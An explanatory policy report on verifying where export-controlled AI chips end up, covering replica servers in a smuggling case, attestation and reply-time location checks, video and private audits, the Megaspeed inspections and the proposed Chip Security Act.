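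The officer may have been deceived and given a favorable rating, but may also have known about the scheme before arriving or become suspicious. BIS helped investigate the case, and the indictment came about three months after the visit, so the check may have contributed to it. The case is therefore good evidence that smugglers thought replicas could pass an end-use check, but weak evidence that the replicas passed. The visit came too late to stop that spring's shipments.

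### Why boxed servers are easier to fake

A replica of a boxed server only has to look right while idle, so it needs a metal case, a plausible label and perhaps some weight inside. Even if each replica cost $1,000 to make, that would be about 0.3 percent of the value of the eight chips in a real server, at $40,000 per chip. Stocks of thousands of identical boxes are normal, so an officer who opens two or three has checked very little of the stock.

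A lithography machine in a working fab would be much harder to imitate. It is connected to the fab's power, cooling and wafer-handling systems, and it prints patterns that other machines etch into the wafer. A fake would have to process wafers in front of the officer, or the fab would have to explain why a machine worth tens of millions of dollars was idle. The fab would also have to deceive or bribe ASML's service engineers.

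Part of this difference comes from whether the equipment is running. Servers running in a data center are harder to fake than servers in a warehouse, and a lithography machine could also be faked until someone opened its crates. But AI servers pass through warehouses in large numbers, and a company can plausibly claim that thousands are waiting for data center space, while it would be strange for a fab to keep dozens of lithography machines in storage.

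The manufacturer's knowledge also protects against fakes only if its staff are honest. In the Super Micro case, those accused of arranging the deception included a co-founder of the company and a manager in its Taiwan office. BIS therefore can't treat a manufacturer's audit as independent confirmation, especially when the manufacturer earns money from the buyer.

### Tests that would expose a replica

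The simplest test is to open some boxes and switch the servers on. The officer should choose the units on the spot, so that the company can't put a few real ones at the front. If every server is a replica, testing one is enough. If half are replicas, testing five gives a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. If a tenth are replicas, the officer needs to test 29 for a 95 percent chance. At half an hour each, 29 servers would take nearly two working days, slightly more than an export control officer now spends on an average check.

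A server that starts up could still be fake, because a cheap computer can be programmed to display a list of expensive chips. A timed calculation is harder to fake. At half its rated speed, an H200 would finish a task of 100,000 trillion 8-bit operations in about 100 seconds, while a chip a hundred times slower would need nearly three hours. The officer should start the server from a drive the officer brings and disconnect it from any network. Otherwise, the server could send the task to a real chip in China and display the answer.

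Attestation can identify the individual chip. Nvidia has built a secret key into each of its main data center chips since the H100. The check has three steps:

1. The officer's laptop sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip uses its key to compute a signature for that number.
3. The laptop checks the signature against the maker's public records.

A replica has no valid key, and a recorded answer fails because the number is new each time. Moving a sticker doesn't help, since the key is inside the chip. The network must be disconnected here too, or a machine in the warehouse could forward the number to the genuine chip. Even a valid signature doesn't show who owns the chip or who will use it next month.

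Both tests need a trained person and enough electricity. An eight-chip server can draw more than 10 kilowatts at full load, and a rented warehouse may not have a suitable supply. The officer could instead seal the chosen servers and have them tested at a data center, though someone trustworthy would have to travel with the servers.

Other checks need no access to the chips. The officer could compare the guides' identity documents with the company's staff records. This can't show that a server is fake, but it could reveal that a broker who doesn't work for the company is running its warehouse. A call to the landlord would have tested the allegedly false leases.

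Inspectors can check servers that are supposed to be running by comparing the site's electricity use with its declared stock. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, 1,000 eight-chip servers need about 16 megawatts. If the site's bills show an average of 2 megawatts, most of the servers are missing, switched off or idle. High consumption is weaker evidence that the chips are there, because older chips or even heaters would also use power. For boxed servers, the comparison shows only whether the company has anywhere to run them.

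Repair records are another clue. At the failure rate mentioned earlier, a buyer running 80,000 chips would replace about 360 a year, so a buyer that size who never reports a fault deserves a closer look.

### What inspections of Megaspeed found

BIS rarely publishes what its officers find at individual sites, so most public information about AI chip inspections comes from criminal cases and companies. Megaspeed is the best-documented example besides the Super Micro warehouses.

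In May 2025, US investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that it did so after Megaspeed resisted inspections of its equipment (The News International, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, 2026).

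Megaspeed gave a different account in November 2026, saying it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a company can let government officials in and still obstruct a supplier. But because Megaspeed is paying for the census, the results will need outside confirmation.

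The only public count is Nvidia's. The company first found about 86,000 of at least 136,000 chips and later "substantially" all of them. Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had not found evidence of diversion by Megaspeed but promised to "get to the bottom" of it (Inquisitr, *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers*, 2026). In November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on the Entity List over suspected diversion (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). The Justice Department is also leading a criminal investigation (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026).

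The new indictment suggests one way chips could be smuggled even if Nvidia's count was complete. According to Inquisitr, Super Micro had put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in February 2025. Prosecutors say that Liaw then asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Shao, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At eight chips per server, that is more than 8,000 chips. It is unclear whether the servers were delivered. But if Megaspeed bought chips under other companies' names, those chips would not be on the list Nvidia was checking against, and Nvidia could find every chip on its list without noticing the others.

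It is also unclear how Nvidia confirmed that the servers it counted were real. The allegations about replicas concern Company-1's warehouses, and prosecutors have not accused Megaspeed of using replicas. Still, Nvidia's later visits included warehouses, where replicas could fool a count done without power-on tests or attestation.

Smugglers may not need replicas if they can move real servers after an inspection. The Next Web, citing Tom's Hardware, describes an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia, passed audits there and then sent the chips onward. This is a secondhand account of an unproven claim, so it is much weaker evidence than the Super Micro footage. But the method would defeat every authenticity test described here, because the chips would be genuine and in the right place on the day of the visit. To catch it, inspectors would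 have to return unannounced or be able to locate the chips between visits.

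## What could verify chips that visits cannot reach?

Software can estimate a running AI chip's location without a site visit, for a few dollars per chip per year. It can't find a chip that is still in its box, and it doesn't show who is using a running one. Cameras, private auditors, customer checks and reports from approved data centers could fill some of these gaps, but most depend on information from the seller or owner.

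Avellar and Grunewald compare ten methods that could be in place within about a year. Two are site visits and random return requests. The table shows the other eight, with their ratings of how well each would detect violations.

| Method | What it checks | Who would run it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification by reply time | Where a running chip is | Chipmakers, with exporters or owners | High |
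| Fixed cameras | Whether chips are in a building | BIS or private auditors | Medium |
| Video walkthroughs | Whether chips are in a building | BIS or private auditors | Medium |
| Tracing shipping papers | Whether chips went where the exporter said | BIS, exporters or private auditors | Low |
| Enhanced customer checks | Who the buyer really is | Exporters or private auditors | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Whether exporters did those checks | Private auditors and BIS | Medium |
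| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Whether the declared use is plausible | Private auditors | Low |
| Audits of computing power | How much each cloud customer receives | Cloud companies, reporting to BIS or auditors | Medium |

As with return requests, "high" means even a state-backed smuggler would find the method hard to evade, and "low" means a smuggler with moderate resources could defeat it.

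### How reply times reveal location

GPS is a poor way to locate AI chips, because its signals often can't get through data center walls and a smuggler can fake them, as Mulligan (2025) explains in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The leading proposal instead measures how quickly a chip answers a message. It combines attestation with "landmark" servers, which stand at known places:

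1. A landmark sends the chip a new random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

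A reply after 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within 100 km of the landmark. Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from one of them after 2 milliseconds. That chip must be within 200 km of the landmark. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fiber.

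This gives a maximum distance, not an exact position. The chip is usually much closer than the limit because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. Signing also takes time, and 10 milliseconds of it would add 1,000 km to the limit unless the operator knew the minimum signing time and subtracted it. Replies to several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

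Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* estimates that locating a chip by its reply time is precise to within tens to hundreds of miles. That is enough to tell Malaysia from most of China, but not one warehouse from the next. The method is less useful near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip that replies to a landmark there after 2 milliseconds could still be in China.

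### Cost and current use

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, would cost under $1 million to develop. The landmarks would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip for a million chips and a tenth of that for ten million. Each added chip costs almost nothing, since a landmark only has to exchange a short message with it. Checking a million chips every hour would take about 280 exchanges per second across the network.

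The price per chip is similar to the earlier estimate of about $9 for officers to read every serial number once. For the same money, landmarks could check each chip thousands of times a year.

Mulligan reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. The abstract of IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the study Avellar and Grunewald cite for their costs, gives a lower total, probably less than $1 million to set up and maintain a software-only system for several years. That figure may assume a smaller network. Even $12.5 million is only a little more than the price of four 72-chip racks.

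Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the technology already works on Nvidia's H100. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to protect its own AI chips against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

Nvidia announced its own software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional way for customers to monitor their chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The free tool uses server data and reply times to judge whether chips are at authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000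 chips, which is probably about 1 percent of the world stock, since Epoch AI's figures imply a stock of at least 9 million.

Nvidia's requirement is an advance, because neoclouds such as Megaspeed are among the riskiest large buyers. But Nvidia earns money from the customers it monitors, and it is unclear whether BIS will receive the results. Nvidia also declined to tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia can enforce the requirement mainly by refusing to sell to customers who don't comply, which matters little to a company that already has all the chips it wants.

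### What reply times miss

The biggest gap is the period before anyone switches the chips on. A chip in a crate or warehouse can't respond to a landmark server, so a smuggler can divert it on the way to its declared data center, as prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case.

A deadline for first contact would narrow this gap. If every chip had been required to respond to a landmark within 60 days of delivery, servers that went to China in May 2025 would have triggered an alert by about July, before replicas were allegedly shown to auditors in August. An honest buyer whose data center was late could ask for more time, and BIS would then know which warehouse to visit.

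Owners can also disconnect their chips. Burga argues that this would itself be a useful warning, since BIS could concentrate on the chips that do not respond and worry less about the rest. This works only if few lawfully held chips fail to respond. Repairs, network failures and secure sites with no internet connection would all cause false alarms.

An owner gains little by slowing down the replies, because a slower reply only increases the chip's maximum possible distance and can't make a distant chip look close. Mulligan notes that an implausibly large search area would suggest tampering.

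Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could also use unusually fast connections to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. A fast private line can make a distant chip look close if the operator converts times into distances using typical internet delays, but not if the operator assumes that every signal took the fastest possible path. Because radio signals travel about 50 percent faster than signals in fiber, a cautious operator would allow 150 km for each millisecond of round-trip time instead of 100. The operator would then need more landmarks or have to accept more inconclusive results.

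Two other attacks are more serious. Someone who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements, and someone who extracts a chip's secret key can answer from another place. Mulligan quotes James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, as saying that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and difficult to remove. A government laboratory might still extract one key, but extracting thousands would be much harder if the attack has to be repeated on each chip.

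The "high" rating therefore seems fair for brokers and ordinary companies. It is less certain for state-backed smugglers, because there appears to be no public test of the method against a determined attacker. Even a perfect system would not reveal remote use by a Chinese company.

### Video inspections

Cameras can show things that reply times can't, such as whether a warehouse is full of unopened boxes. Nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already rely on cameras sealed in containers that reveal tampering, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS or private auditors run similar cameras in data centers.

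One proposal for sites without fixed cameras is a video walkthrough. A staff member carries a camera through the building while an auditor decides where to go, which servers to open and which serial numbers to show. The auditor also asks staff to do things they can't prepare for, such as holding up a code.

The main expense of a walkthrough is probably the auditor's time. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the average cost of an additional BIS employee at $240,000 a year, or about $136 an hour. At that rate, a walkthrough that takes four hours with preparation would cost about $545. That is about 5 cents per chip at a site with 10,000 chips and $5 per chip for a buyer with 100. The walkthrough is also far cheaper than sending an officer abroad to see a small buyer.

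The main weakness is that the site's own staff control what the auditor sees. AI can now generate convincing live video, so a company could replace the real feed with a fake one. Avellar and Grunewald recommend encrypting the video, using cameras that prove their identity with a built-in key, and placing each camera in view of another. Laser scanners could also detect movement around the racks, so a cheat would have to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

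These measures protect the video but can't show that the hardware in it is genuine. An auditor watching by video can't feel whether a server is warm or too light, so replicas might fool auditors more easily on camera than in person. Attestation would help if the auditor chose the server and sent the random number, but staff could still pass the number to a genuine chip elsewhere and return its response.

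Cameras also cover only the places that owners declare, so a smuggler could keep chips in an undeclared warehouse. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on declared nuclear sites, which is partly why it failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program before the 1990s. There is no public sign that BIS uses video to verify AI chips, but it could probably start with video walkthroughs soon because they need no new hardware in the chips.

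### Private auditors

BIS could also let private auditors do much of the routine checking. It would accredit the firms, set the rules and review their reports, and exporters or data centers would pay for the audits. No such system exists yet, but IAPS published a separate proposal for one in March 2026.

An auditor can do nearly everything an officer does during a visit, including reading labels, comparing inventories and asking staff to switch servers on. If auditors cost as much per hour as BIS employees, reading all 2,500 tray labels at a site with 10,000 chips would cost about $11,000, or just over $1 per chip. For a buyer with 100 chips, a one-day visit would cost about $11 per chip. Travel would add to both costs, though firms with local offices could keep travel costs low.

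Audit firms can expand faster than BIS because they can hire as demand for audits grows, while BIS can hire only as many people as Congress pays for. A rule requiring annual audits would create that demand.

Auditors may also want to please whoever hires them, as the allegedly "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case suggests. BIS could assign auditors itself, collect the audit fees and send officers to repeat a few audits unannounced. Without such precautions, private audits could produce a false record that the chips are in place, making diversion harder to detect.

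### What sellers know about buyers

According to Avellar and Grunewald, most exporters collect only basic information about a buyer before a sale, such as its address, registration and financial statements. For risky sales, Avellar and Grunewald would also require the names of the buyer's real owners, the address where the chips will run and a search for links to restricted companies. Commercial software can do much of this search automatically.

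A thorough check costs the same whether the customer buys eight chips or 8,000. If it cost $5,000, it would add $5 per chip to an order of 1,000 chips, but $625 per chip to an order of eight. BIS would probably have to exempt small orders, and smugglers could then exploit the exemption.

A customer check can prevent a bad sale, which no inspection after delivery can do. But it ends when the chips ship. It also works poorly when a broker sets up a new company with clean records, or when the seller knows only the distributor and not the final customer.

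Sellers may also not want to check closely where their chips go. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), a commentary first published by Fortune, argues that Nvidia grew by selling to everyone without needing to know where its chips ended up. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. In December 2026, he told senators that he believed smuggling was taking place (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

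Nvidia is now spending more on these checks. Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), lists a new chief compliance officer, a vice president of global intelligence and a board committee on export controls. He adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling". If prosecutors are right about Megaspeed, Nvidia's earlier checks failed with one of its most important customers in Southeast Asia.

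Independent audits could show whether exporters do their checks. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, exporters would upload a report on each large customer, and BIS software would compare the reports with licenses and shipping records. The software could flag any large customer without a report. An exporter could avoid a flag by splitting one customer's orders among several names.

### Who gets the computing power?

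Auditors could examine cloud companies' billing records and logs of which customer used which chips. When Avellar and Grunewald wrote their paper, US rules didn't directly cover remote access, so they presented these audits mainly as a future option. The audits are much more relevant under the November 2026 rule, which limits customers from China and certain other countries to 12 million TPP.

Two quantities matter here. Capacity is how much computing power a customer can use at one time, and it determines whether a data center exceeds the 12 million limit. The total amount of computing is

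operations = peak speed per chip × share of peak speed used × seconds × number of chips

A customer with 750 H200s would be just below the limit. At 40 percent of their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, those chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 195 days. An auditor who looked only at capacity would find nothing wrong, even though the customer had done enough computing to train a large model.

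A customer could also rent from several unconnected data centers and stay below the limit at each one. Cloud companies would have to share information to notice this, as banks do to detect fraud. They already keep the records for billing, so audits should cost little per chip, but customers may object to outsiders seeing the records. The audits also depend on cloud companies identifying their customers correctly.

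### Validated end-user status for data centers

One program already collects some of this information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended validated end-user status to data centers in countries where AI chips need a license, except countries under a US arms embargo.

Applicants must list their current and potential customers, explain any ties to restricted companies and describe their physical and computer security. BIS and the other agencies also consider whether the host government has given assurances about how the technology will be used. Approved data centers must agree to on-site reviews by US officials and can't pass their chips to another company without separate permission.

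Every six months, an approved data center must send BIS:

- an inventory of the controlled items it has received
- the dates on which they arrived and who received them
- a description of how it is using its computing power
- a list of its customers and what they use

These reports would give an officer a current inventory to compare with the racks and a customer list to compare with the billing records. BIS lacks both for most buyers. The burden would fall mainly on the data center. If the work took two employees at $240,000 each per year, a site with 10,000 chips would pay $48 per chip per year. Larger sites would pay much less per chip.

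But the program is voluntary, so smugglers are unlikely to join. It will mostly attract large companies that were already fairly trustworthy. BIS expected the rule to lead to only about ten applications, and it is unclear how many data centers have the status now. Companies also write the reports themselves, so BIS still has to verify some of them.

BIS has also tried to tie this status to location verification. Burga writes that a later version of the status, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, required applicants to be able to verify that chips had not left the destination country. The rule listed reply times as one possible method. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, but BIS could reuse the idea.

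Burga would go further and give chips with good security features easier access to foreign markets. Under this proposal, a company in a higher-risk country could import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license if the chips had such features, but only 200 otherwise. Those limits were tied to the abandoned rule, but the same incentive could work for the five countries that now need licenses because of diversion risk, for example through faster approval. Burga would not extend it to China or Russia, because their governments might be able to defeat the security features.

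### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of these methods. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification on export-controlled AI chips. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed on March 26, 2026 also allowed other methods, such as on-site audits, so Commerce could comply without requiring any chip to report its location.

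Rehman points out that the committee also gave Commerce a year to introduce the first requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. Commerce would have the same year to write a rule on reporting chips whose location a company can't confirm. It would then have up to two years to assess stronger security features and another two to require them, so those features might not arrive until late 2030.

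The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to require the equivalent of ten more BIS employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The office's estimate lists work on regulations, licenses, unlicensed exporters and reports to Congress, but not visits to sites where chips have gone missing. If the new methods produce many alarms, BIS will need more staff than the estimate assumes.

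*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on the defense bill containing the act in the week of its release. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days.

### Objections to tracking chips

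The chip industry's main technical objection, that tracking may be infeasible, has become harder to defend now that Nvidia requires some customers to use a tracking tool. The industry's concern about reliability is still reasonable, because a tool for export enforcement has to work even when a chip's owner tries to feed it false data, unlike a tool that helps honest customers monitor their own chips.

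Nvidia has also objected on security grounds, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Critics compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US proposal that would have given the government access to encrypted communications.

Supporters reply that a location check needs only a short message and reveals nothing about the work running on the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids the features Nvidia fears. The fund adds that owners of sites without an internet connection could use on-site audits instead.

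This answers the strongest version of the objection, but not all of it. The fear of kill switches had some basis, since Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, originally also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. New firmware can also contain mistakes that attackers might use. Independent testing before release and keeping the location software separate from the rest of the chip would reduce that risk.

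China has objected too. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, but Chinese customers might still avoid chips with location verification and buy from Huawei instead.

Losing some of those customers may be acceptable for US policy, since the chips that most need tracking are the ones not supposed to reach China. In other countries, tracking could even help US companies, because Washington might approve sales it would otherwise refuse. But location verification would add little for H200s that BIS licenses for China. A reply showing that a chip is still in China doesn't reveal whether the licensed buyer or a military laboratory is using it, and the Chinese government could refuse to allow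 landmarks on its territory.

### Sending officers where something looks wrong

Avellar and Grunewald recommend using the methods in layers. They would use reply times to monitor running chips continuously and video to follow up on problems. Officers or auditors would visit the riskiest sites and those with unexplained results. Customer checks would come before the sale, and shipping records and first-contact deadlines could cover the period before installation.

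Take the earlier example of a million chips spread over 90 large sites and 1,000 small buyers. Visiting everyone each quarter would take about 4,400 visits a year. Suppose instead that one owner in ten has chips that go silent or answer too slowly in a given quarter:

1. The software flags 109 owners.
2. Repair records and reports of network failures explain half of the cases, which leaves about 55.
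3. Video walkthroughs settle four-fifths of those.
4. Officers visit the remaining 11.

That makes 44 visits a year. BIS should also visit some owners at random, because otherwise it would never inspect a smuggler who had fooled the software. With 100 random visits, the total would be 144, or about 8 percent of the checks BIS made in fiscal 2025.

The shares in this example are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If half of all owners raised an alarm each quarter, officers would make about 220 follow-up visits a year, which is still manageable. Missing a smuggler who raises no alarm is the more dangerous error. Chips that nobody registered would not appear in the system, so BIS would still need informants, customs data and investigators to find them.

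### More officers or better data?

BIS could instead spend the money on more officers. At the average cost of the enforcement positions in its 2026 budget request, 18 more would cost about $8.5 million a year, which is within the cost range for a worldwide landmark network. At the 2025 rate of checks per officer, they could make about 2,400 more checks a year.

Unlike software, officers can open a box, question a manager, notice that a supposed data center has no power supply and collect evidence for a court. They can also check aircraft parts and machine tools. Extra officers would probably help more than landmarks with unopened servers and unfamiliar small buyers. But 18 officers can't come close to checking a million chips that are already running every hour.

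Location alarms or more officers would be partly wasted without better data systems. An alarm that arrived in BIS's current case management system could sit unread for months, as completed checks in China and Hong Kong did. Reports from additional officers could too, since they would go into the same system.

Avellar and Grunewald propose an online platform where exporters and auditors would upload their records and software would check them for contradictions. They don't estimate its cost, but much of the benefit would not depend on new chip technology or foreign cooperation. BIS could begin by matching the serial numbers that manufacturers already have to each chip's first buyer, and by automatically flagging every failed check when the same buyer applies for another license.
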